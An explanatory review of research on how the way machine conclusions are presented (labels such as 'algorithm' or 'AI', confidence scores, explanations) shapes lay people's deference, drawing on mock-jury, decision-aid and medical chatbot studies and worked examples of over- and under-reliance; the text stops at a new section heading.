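# How the Presentation of Machine Conclusions Affects Lay Reliance on Them

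## What lay deference to machines is and how it is measured

Lay deference to machines is the weight that people without technical training give to a machine's conclusion when making a final decision themselves. The machine may be a program that compares bullets or faces, a statistical tool that estimates a defendant's risk of re-arrest, or a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. Psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars study how much people defer and whether the way the conclusion is presented affects this. Deference, which much of the literature calls reliance, is a matter of behaviour, so someone who claims to distrust computers but adopts their answers is still deferring to them.

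In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) asked online participants to act as jurors in an attempted robbery trial. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a gun from a car and a bullet from the crime scene. A firearms examiner testified that the crime-scene bullet and a bullet test-fired from the gun came out of the same barrel, and that a computer program had compared scans of the two and produced a match score of 0.989 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second witness, who had helped develop the program, explained how it works and its limits. The score measures how similar the bullets are, but a juror could easily mistake it for the probability that one gun fired both.

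Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Most could consult a chatbot. Two participants typed very similar accounts of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care. Each saw only their own reply and had to decide whether to act on it.

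In either scene, a lawyer or a software designer could change much of the presentation without changing the machine's conclusion. The source label could attribute the conclusion to an "algorithm", an "AI" or an "expert". The presentation could include a number, such as the match score or a confidence score, which rates the system's certainty about that one output. The wording could be tentative or assured, long or short, with or without a disclaimer. The conclusion may also come with a picture or an explanation that gives reasons, sources or an account of the method. Rogers and Vanderplas showed some participants photographs of bullets and charts of the program's scores, and gave others only the text.

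Changing how a machine's conclusions are presented may only make people follow the machine more (or less), or it may help them follow it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. This distinction matters, but a surprising number of experiments collect or count their data in ways that cannot reveal it.

### Two kinds of experiment

In a decision-aid experiment, people answer questions with advice from a real or simulated machine, and the researchers know the correct answers. In the usual two-step procedure, the participant answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this format to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies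 that measured whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure.

Researchers who know the correct answer can count how often people follow the machine when it is wrong (over-reliance) and how often they reject it when it is right (under-reliance). In the medical study, for example, the three language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. Some of the gap came from users who left out symptoms, but the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and many users did not include it in their final answer.

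Bean and colleagues also measured how well people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users finally listed, so users' choices barely improved accuracy. The models date from 2024 and newer ones would score higher alone, but a better model does not by itself make users better at judging which suggestions to keep.

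The weaknesses of decision-aid studies are mostly in their tasks. Raees and Papangelis object that 20 of their 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers. That is a fair objection to research on doctors, but it matters much less when lay people are the subject. A more serious problem is that participants often judge things they have no stake in, for small payments, in a single sitting. Most tasks also have one right answer, so participants can accept or reject the machine's answer as a whole, whereas a chatbot's reply can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next.

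Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, which let researchers control when the advice was wrong but risked creating an artificial pattern of errors. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants judged which of two countries had the larger population, and the advice always favoured the country they had not picked, so it was wrong exactly when they were right. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot establish whether people respond to the machine's own accuracy.

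In mock-jury experiments, people who would qualify for jury service read or watch trial material and then give a verdict, a probability of guilt, or ratings of the evidence. The defendant is usually fictional, so there is no correct answer to check their responses against, and researchers compare groups instead. Rogers and Vanderplas randomly assigned participants to twelve versions of their case, in which the examiner reported an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result, with or without the algorithm, and with or without pictures. A difference between groups in such a study is evidence that the version affected jurors' responses, but it doesn't show whether the effect was an improvement. If algorithm testimony raised the conviction rate, the same verdicts could mean that jurors were too sceptical without it or too credulous with it.

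One partial remedy is to compare jurors with a Bayesian norm. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence should equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two items share a source than if they do not. A juror who starts out 10% sure that the items share a source (odds of 1 to 9) and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 90 should end at odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. If that juror ends at 50%, they have given the evidence too little weight. The norm depends on a sound likelihood ratio, which a match score of 0.989 does not provide, and it takes the juror's starting belief as given.

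Researchers can also vary the strength of the evidence and check whether belief changes with it. Garrett and colleagues (2018), whose fingerprint study Rogers and Vanderplas cite, found no significant difference in how likely jurors thought it was that the defendant was the source, whether the reported ratio was 10 or 100,000. Such a flat response is a warning sign even when nobody knows the truth. The bullet study is less useful here because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner in its transcripts, so jurors never saw the algorithm make an error. Ratings of reliability and credibility also clustered near the top of the scale in every condition, leaving little room to detect an effect.

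Rogers and Vanderplas acknowledge the other limits. Online participants may not resemble jurors, lawyers do not select them as they would a jury, the testimony is short and presented in isolation, and there is no deliberation. Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites findings that student and community samples differ negligibly and that at most 15% of jurors change their minds in deliberation. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony* cites earlier work in which the mode of presentation, such as a written transcript, did not significantly affect verdicts, but acknowledges that participants know their verdict has no consequences. *Perceptions of Multiple Perpetrator Rape in the Courtroom* quotes the jury researcher Diamond's view that individual responses generally predict what juries do.

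Research on forensic evidence suggests that an effect found among people who read a transcript alone may shrink or grow in a jury room. Nicholas Schweitzer of Arizona State University filmed a dramatised trial and had mock juries deliberate on it. According to Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, the possibility of exculpatory evidence did not sway jurors at first, but its influence grew as they talked. Schweitzer's cases depended on fingerprints and bite marks, which are closer to a match score than the evidence in most mock trials. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* describes better simulations, which use hour-long films scripted with legal professionals and acted in a real courtroom. Such films are expensive, and most researchers make do with text.

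### Counting deference

Where the answer is a quantity, researchers mostly use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a car repair will cost £400, a machine estimates £600, and the person settles on £450. The person has moved £50 of the £200 towards the machine's estimate, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the person's first estimate. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice, or from one in which half adopted it and half ignored it.

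The weight of advice also does not show whether a person relied on the advice as much as they should have. If the person's and the machine's errors are unbiased and independent, and the machine's typical error is half the size of the person's, the most accurate final estimate gives the machine a weight of 0.8. In that case, the person with the car, who gave it a weight of 0.25, relied on it far too little. If the machine's errors had been twice as large as the person's, the best weight would have been 0.2, and 0.25 would have been about right.

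For choices between fixed answers, the counterpart is the switch rate. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. They distinguish it from the agreement rate, which is the share of all final answers that match the machine's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who answered before seeing the machine's advice had already given the same answer in 89% of the cases where the advice was correct and 26% of those where it was incorrect. Measuring only final agreement would therefore have made these participants seem good at judging when to trust the machine, although most of the pattern was present before they saw the advice.

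Researchers calculate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance by splitting the switch rate according to whether the machine was right, but studies use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that measured over-reliance as a share of all the machine's wrong outputs, including those where the person had made the same mistake unaided. Another ten counted only cases where the person's first answer was right and the machine's was wrong, or the reverse. Percentages from the two groups are not comparable. The narrower base is better for judging presentation, because a format can only cause people to switch to the machine's answer if their first answer was different.

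The same counts also give sensitivity, which is the difference between how often people follow correct outputs and how often they follow incorrect ones. It is zero for someone who follows both equally often. A person who switches to the machine's answer in 70% of the disagreements where the machine is right and 30% of those where it is wrong has a sensitivity of 40 percentage points.

Stated trust is easy to collect but is a much weaker measure. People may say they trust a system because it agrees with them, or may distrust it and follow it anyway because they have nothing better. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such impressions do not necessarily reveal whether reliance is appropriate. Two studies of medical chatbots show how much ratings can vary. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers. On average, about 75% of participants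 judged an accurate answer to be accurate, while about 23% judged an inaccurate answer to be accurate, which suggests that participants were good at spotting errors. By contrast, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that lay people rated the low-accuracy answers of an older model about as highly as answers from doctors.

Differences in the errors probably explain much of the contrast. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write deliberately inaccurate advice and labelled it themselves, without a clinician's check. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the errors arose in ordinary use and physicians identified them, so they were presumably harder for lay people to spot. Both studies asked people what they would do, and neither observed what they actually did.

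### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the two are easily confused. A machine is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A machine that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help a user decide which answers to reject.

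It would help if right answers carried higher scores than wrong ones, a property called separation. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an example of separation without calibration, with confidence of 100% on every correct answer and 99% on every incorrect one. A user who knew the pattern could sort the answers perfectly, but one who took the numbers at face value would follow all of them. One common measure of separation, described in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Psychologists call this property metacognitive sensitivity. It describes the machine's scores, whereas sensitivity as defined above describes the people who use them.

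In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied separation across four groups while holding the machine's accuracy at 66%. Their 110 participants watched moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was most numerous, first alone and then with a machine's answer and confidence score. Participants' final answers were correct 67% of the time when separation was 0.5 and 78% of the time when it was 0.99. A fifth group also reached 78% with a machine that was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves, but whose scores had almost perfect separation.

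So a less accurate machine can be the more useful adviser if its user can see when it is likely to fail. The experiment made this easier for participants by showing them the correct answer after each of 100 trials, which let them work out how reliable the scores were. Calibration matters more for someone like a juror, who decides a single case without feedback and can only take the number at face value.

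### When following the machine is the right choice

People cannot choose to follow a machine only when it is right, because they would need to know the answer already. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information available at the time of the decision. The benchmark is therefore matched deference, which rises and falls with the machine's actual chance of being right compared with the person's own. In a single yes/no case where both kinds of error are equally bad, matched deference means following the machine when, given everything shown, it is more likely to be right than the person is.

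Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into quantities that an experimenter can calculate. They treat a decision-maker as choosing between two recommendations, the person's unaided answer and the machine's answer. Reliance is the probability of choosing the machine's answer when the two differ, since it cannot be measured when they agree. The baseline for performance is the expected score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the machine or always keeping one's own answer. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, given all the information displayed, and chooses accordingly. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the largest possible gain from combining person and machine.

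Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 yes/no cases. The person alone is right in 60 and the machine in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 48 cases and both wrong in 8. They disagree in the remaining 44, of which the machine is right in 32 and the person in 12, so the person's final accuracy depends on which answer they choose in those 44 cases.

| Policy in the 44 disagreements | Follows when the machine is right (of 32) | Follows when the machine is wrong (of 12) | Correct out of 100 |
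|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Follows half, regardless | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| Follows three quarters, regardless | 24 | 9 | 75 |
| Always follows | 32 | 12 | 80 |
| Follows 75% when it is right, 25% when it is wrong | 24 | 3 | 81 |

The first four rows differ by an overall shift, a change in deference to correct and incorrect outputs alike. Sensitivity is zero in each, but each increase in deference improves the result. A person who goes from deferring half the time to three quarters of the time accepts nine wrong answers instead of six, which is more over-reliance by the usual count, but gets five more cases right overall. More deference helps here because the machine is right in most of the disagreements.

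Counting errors without a benchmark can therefore mislead a designer. The person who follows three quarters of the time makes 25 mistakes. In 17 of them, the final answer matches a wrong output from the machine (nine where the person switched to it and eight where both were wrong from the start). In the other eight, the person rejected a correct output. This looks like over-reliance, although the person would make fewer mistakes by following the machine every time. Guo and colleagues identify this contradiction in published research on teams that scored below the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but whose losses came mainly from accepting wrong advice.

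The person in the last row of the table follows the machine in 27 of the 44 disagreements, fewer than the person who follows three quarters of them, but scores higher than any blanket policy because of a sensitivity of 50 points. The gain over always following is only one case, which is a reason to expect less from a better display when people work with a much more accurate machine.

Real formats often change deference and sensitivity at once. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a clear example, though it studied physicians rather than lay people. Doctors whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time when no citation supported it and 77% when one did. Doctors whose own answer was right switched to incorrect advice 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% with one. With a citation, doctors followed correct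 advice more often by 43 points and incorrect advice by 57, so sensitivity, the gap between the two rates, was 12 points instead of 26. Answers with a supporting citation may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Such a shift can help or harm, depending on whether the machine or the person is right more often. If the physicians' rates applied to the 100 cases above, the score would rise from 70 to 77, even though sensitivity would halve. If the person were right in 80 cases and the machine in 60, the same shift would lower the score from about 82 to 68.

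The benchmark, or ideal score, depends on what the display reveals. Suppose the machine marks each answer "high" or "low" confidence, and in the 44 disagreements the "high" mark falls on 24 of the 32 correct answers and 3 of the 12 incorrect ones. When the mark is "high", the machine is right in 24 of 27 cases. When it is "low", the machine is right in 8 of 17 and the person in the other 9. The best policy is to follow "high" and reject "low", which reproduces the last row of the table, so the benchmark is 81 against a baseline of 80. Marks that separated right from wrong perfectly would raise the benchmark to 92. Without marks or any other information to go on, it would be 80.

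The framework also splits a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Someone who follows the machine in a random half of disagreements scores 70, 11 points below the benchmark. If they had followed it equally often but only on answers marked "high", they would have scored about 77. Roughly four of the missing points therefore come from following too seldom (reliance loss), and seven from following in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Information on the machine's general accuracy might correct the first, but correcting the second requires something that varies from case to case.

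Guo and colleagues applied this division to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of the results. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with AI help and did better than both the AI alone and their own unaided performance. They relied on the AI somewhat more than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. In another, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human's opinion, so no display could have made the team much better than the AI alone.

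The third, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), concerned predictions of re-arrest. People who recorded their own prediction before seeing the machine's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance than people who saw the machine's from the start, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Most decision-aid studies ask people for their own answer first, but most chatbot users never write one down, so laboratory figures may make the public's level of reliance look slightly more appropriate than it is.

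The example of 100 cases rests on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that the person's errors and the machine's are independent. People and machines often get the same hard cases wrong, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that for an ideal user, any overlap between what the machine adds and what the person already knows reduces the benefit. If all 20 of the machine's errors fell among the person's 40, the two would disagree in 20 cases and the machine would be right in every one, so even a perfectly discerning person could do no better than always follow it.

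The other assumption is that all errors are equally bad. In a criminal trial they are not, because the law treats a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal. Guo and colleagues allow for this by scoring decisions by their payoff, so that the ideal decision-maker chooses the answer with the better expected payoff. If a program is more likely than a juror to be right about a bullet, the juror should defer to it on that question, but still has to decide whether any remaining doubt is reasonable. Their framework covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it does not neatly fit a verdict, which draws on everything else in the trial.

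## What the label "algorithm" or "AI" does

The source label is the easiest part of a presentation to change. A company can describe the same estimate as the work of an algorithm, an AI or a group of people, and sometimes more than one of these descriptions is true. To isolate the label's effect, researchers give people identical advice and vary only its stated source. Any difference in how much people defer to the advice then comes from what they already believe about machines and other people.

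The terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" come from two separate papers. The papers measured different things and mostly agree where they overlap, although writers often cite them as contradictory.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how well past business students had done, as a percentile of their class. The model made the same predictions from the same information. Before betting, some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and got feedback, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine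 their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where the human forecasts contained 90–97% more error than the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the gap was not statistically significant in one study.

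In the first study, participants who had watched only the model make errors judged it more accurately but still greatly overestimated themselves. They expected 28% of the model's forecasts to fall within 5 percentiles of the truth, while the control group expected 47%. The average bonuses imply that the true figure was about 18%. But those who had watched only the model also expected 33% of their own forecasts to be that close, when the true figure was about 14%. Matched deference depends on comparing the model's accuracy with one's own, and these participants had become more realistic only about the model.

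But beliefs about accuracy do not explain everything. People who had seen both forecasters still expected slightly more hits from the model than from themselves, and most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human anyway. In later studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently, and themselves better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who thinks this way may expect a person, but not a machine, to correct an error.

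Earlier research had found that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. Convention may be part of the reason, because a human decision is usually the established way of doing things, so an algorithm that fails has also departed from custom. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) examined this explanation in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, which reports two studies with 1,199 people. To offset the bias, they described the algorithm as the conventional method.

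The 2015 studies varied whether people had seen the forecasters perform. They did not isolate the effect of the label, because the model and the humans made different forecasts and the model's were better.

### Identical advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, kept the advice the same and varied its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he actually weighed 164), and could then revise their guess. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to past participants or to an algorithm that had run calculations on their estimates. People gave the advice a mean weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people.

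The result held in tasks that seem less suited to a machine. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's advice a weight of 0.21. When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a date with someone in a photograph, the weights were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people. Logg and colleagues also showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a professional society for the study of judgement, and paid them for predicting the result accurately. On average, the researchers predicted that human advice would get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but the algorithm's advice got 0.11 more.

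The human label made the advice sound better in some experiments than in others. In the photograph and song tasks, it described an average of many people's estimates, which is a fair comparison for an algorithm. In another experiment it described "another participant", and participants could reasonably expect one anonymous guesser to be worse than a computer. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and the other participant's 0.35, and when they could choose their adviser, 75% picked the algorithm. Some of that preference may be a reasonable inference about quality. The first experiment is better evidence of a pure label effect, because both descriptions mentioned the same kind of underlying estimates.

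More deference to the algorithm made people more accurate in the photograph task, but only because the advice was nearly perfect. In a further experiment, 671 people learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. By the usual rules for combining estimates, they should have given the single person a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of about 1. They gave 0.24 and 0.34, so they followed the algorithm more but fell further short of the benchmark for it, by about 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person. Comparing only the two labels would therefore suggest appreciation of the algorithm, even though people severely under-relied on it relative to the benchmark.

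Lay people were more open to the advice than specialists were. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they ended up less accurate than the lay participants.

### Why the two findings differ

Whether participants had already seen the algorithm err explains most of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues measured deference before anyone had seen the algorithm perform. They point out that participants in the 2015 studies had also preferred the model or been indifferent before seeing it perform. On this reading, people start out willing to follow a machine and lose that willingness when they watch it fail. The pattern has exceptions, though. Logg and colleagues cite 1999 work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an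 "expert system" to a human adviser after seeing it err.

Reliance on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked 403 people, before they had made any estimate, whose answer should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, which would probably reduce reliance on human advisers too.

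Participants in the two papers also made different kinds of commitment. Those who revised a guess towards an algorithm's estimate kept control of the answer and could move only part of the way, while those who tied ten payments to a model gave up that control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) treats this as a trade between control and a better outcome, and disputes the idea that people hesitate to use machines by default. Jurors and chatbot users are mostly like the participants who revised a guess, since they receive advice and make the decision themselves.

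The effect of the type of task is harder to pin down. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that aversion is greater for subjective tasks that seem to require human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites another of their results, that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends more on how effective they believe it is than on any discomfort they feel. The dating experiment does not clearly contradict the finding about subjective tasks. Although romance is a subjective topic, participants were predicting a stranger's ratings, a forecasting problem with numerical data behind it, rather than choosing a partner for themselves. In other studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred friends to recommendation software for books, films and jokes.

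### Where the average effect stands

People respond slightly less favourably to AI than to humans on average, though the studies don't show a single tendency. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), the largest recent synthesis of consumer research, combines 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments. The average Cohen's d is −0.21, meaning that responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable. If one person judged the AI version and another the human version, the second would give the more favourable response about 56% of the time.

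Effects vary widely around this average. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so a slight overall aversion is fairly well established. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study might fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. A designer who knew only the average could not predict whether the label "AI" would raise or lower deference in a new product. The synthesis argues that resistance to AI depends on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

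*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, another meta-analysis, tries to predict when people favour AI over humans, using 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. It proposes that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the answer to be tailored to an individual. Where both conditions hold, the average effect is 0.27 in favour of AI, and where either fails, people favour humans. This fits the older experiments reasonably well. Guessing a weight from a photograph meets both conditions, but choosing a film for oneself does not meet the second.

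By the same logic, a label such as "algorithm" should increase reliance on a machine that compares bullets and reduce reliance on one that advises a particular patient. This extrapolation is plausible, but it can't be treated as a finding about jurors, partly because the meta-analyses mix attitudes with behaviour.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a third meta-analysis, which separates bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis finds that the second group strongly prefers human advice. This seems to conflict with the 2019 experiments, whose participants also had to act on the advice but gave the algorithm more weight. The difference in tasks probably matters, since people want tailored advice on a personal problem but not on a weight estimate.

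### The choice of word

"Algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" can all describe the same system, and researchers have tended to use them interchangeably. Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same decision-making systems to lay people under different names and found that the name changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Because the study measured ratings, it shows that people associate different things with these terms, but not how much the terms would affect their behaviour.

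*Not all AI is created equal* found that, across the wider literature, people responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a body, and less negatively to AI assistants or plain algorithms. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the label, because studies of robots and studies of algorithms also differ in their tasks and settings.

Older results for the word "algorithm" may not carry over to "AI", because people may picture different things when they read the two words. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Participants in 2019 were therefore probably deferring to something they pictured as arithmetic. Someone who reads "AI" now may picture a chatbot, which is fluent but known to make things up.

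A label can also describe how a system changes over time. People believe that humans learn from their mistakes but doubt that machines can, so *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested a label that presented the algorithm as one that learns. In five studies of financial and healthcare tasks, with 1,167 people and real payments, people used the algorithm more when it carried this label. Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvement increased use more with the label than without it. This is an unusually encouraging result for a label because it suggests that people became more responsive to the system's accuracy. However, they responded to its overall accuracy, not to which of its answers were right.

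### Why people think machines are more certain

People may defer to a machine partly because they think it is surer of its answer. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested this in seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 online participants each. In most of them, participants looked at two patches of visual noise, one of which concealed a faint striped pattern. They did the task themselves, then watched others do it, some labelled as people and some as machines. After each choice they watched, participants rated how confident the other had seemed, from 0 to 100. The same statistical rules generated the accuracy and speed of both, so the supposed people and machines differed systematically only in their label and, in the first two experiments, a picture.

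The first experiment based both sets of choices on real people's performance. The second based them on a neural network and used fast, regular responses to test whether machine-like behaviour would change the result. The third had no pictures and used the term "computer algorithm" instead of "robot". The fourth used a general-knowledge task, in which the other party chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The sixth used a task of identifying which of six emotions a face displayed.

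| Experiment | Mean confidence attributed to the machine | Mean confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pattern detection, robot, human-like behaviour | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2. Pattern detection, robot, machine-like behaviour | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3. Pattern detection, "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4. Country populations | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6. Emotions in faces | 69.9 | 70.3 |

In every visual experiment, participants attributed more confidence to correct choices than to incorrect ones and, among correct choices, more to easy ones than to hard ones. In the first experiment, they also rated faster responses as more confident for both the human and the robot, and the effect was stronger for the robot. People tend to slow down when unsure, so hesitation is a useful clue to their confidence, but a computer's response time may depend only on its hardware. Colombatto and Fleming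 therefore list speed among the cues likely to mislead users.

The label also made people respond less to a problem's difficulty, although they ought to be warier when a problem is harder. In the first experiment, each step up in the visibility of the pattern, which made the problem easier, raised the confidence attributed to the person by 0.78 points and that attributed to the robot by 0.43. In the second, the figures were 1.32 and 0.64. These are ratings of perceived confidence, however, and people might adjust their actual reliance differently.

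The gap between machine and person was usually largest at the start and narrowed as participants watched more choices, as one would expect if it came from prior beliefs. The emotion task showed no overall gap, which supports the same explanation, because people have less reason to expect a machine to be good at reading faces. In that task, participants attributed more confidence to whichever they watched second, the person or the machine. Some said afterwards that the humans' choices had surprised them, so seeing human errors may have made the machine look better.

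The seventh experiment manipulated the prior belief directly. Participants watched two algorithms, one correct 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. Both algorithms then performed at 65%, without feedback, while participants rated how confident each one seemed. The previously better algorithm received a mean rating of 58.9 and the other 55.1. This is good causal evidence that beliefs about accuracy affect perceived confidence, but a 25-point difference in accuracy changed the ratings by less than 4 points. The labels in the first three experiments produced gaps of 8 to 12 points. Either people come to these studies with very strong beliefs about machines' accuracy, or something besides those beliefs contributes to the labels' effect.

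Only the fifth experiment measured deference. Its 52 participants chose a patch, saw the choice of another person or an algorithm, and could then change their own. They switched in 29.5% of disagreements. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often for the algorithm, but the size of the effect is unclear because the printed estimates for the two advisers, if read as log-odds of switching, convert to rates of 87% and 61%, which do not fit the overall rate. The experiment needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it. Participants also switched more when their first answer was wrong, which shows some sensitivity to error, but they may simply have known when they were guessing. The reported comparison between labels does not separate trials with good advice from trials with bad advice.

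A machine label may also make people less confident in their own judgment. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes research by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which participants did a perceptual task with a partner they were led to believe was either another human or a machine trained to perform equally well. Those who thought their partner was a machine were less confident in their own answers, even when they were right. People who trust the machine more and themselves less have two reasons to switch to its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

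### Labels on text written by AI

Disclosure labels identify a text as written by AI. They are usually meant to make readers more critical, so a test of them should measure whether they change what readers believe as well as what readers think of the text. Evaluators seem to rate literary style lower when a text is attributed to a machine than when it is attributed to a human, and *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes this as an attribution bias in AI evaluators as well as human ones. But style is a matter of taste, and a reader can think less of a paragraph's prose and still accept its argument.

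Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the messages, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the messages were.

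In that study, the label changed what people believed about authorship but nothing else the researchers measured. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes disclosure will protect readers from bad arguments, but it is understandable, because a reader who has followed an argument can judge the argument itself. A weight estimate of 163 pounds comes with no reasons, so its source is nearly all the reader has to judge it by. Labels probably matter most for bare conclusions like this, and many forensic and diagnostic outputs reach lay people in that form.

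### What a label cannot tell people

A label such as "AI" is the same on a system's correct outputs and its mistakes, so it mainly raises or lowers people's reliance on both.

Whether a label improves people's estimates depends on how accurate the machine is. In the photograph experiment, the label raised the weight people gave to advice from 0.30 to 0.45. If the person's and the machine's errors are unbiased and independent, and the machine's typical error is half the person's, that increase lowers the typical error of the final estimate from 72% of the person's unaided error to 59%. If the machine's typical error is twice the person's, the same increase in weight raises it from 92% to 105%, so the person would have done better to ignore the advice.

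A label could still improve sensitivity by prompting people to check each answer more carefully. Studies that vary only the label show little sign of this, and most could not have detected it. Logg and colleagues gave nearly everyone good advice, so they could test whether a label increased deference but not whether people would have resisted a bad estimate with the same label. The same problem arises when a witness tells jurors that an algorithm agreed with the firearms examiner, because the word "algorithm" would be equally accurate if the program had matched the wrong gun.

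## Confidence scores shown with an output

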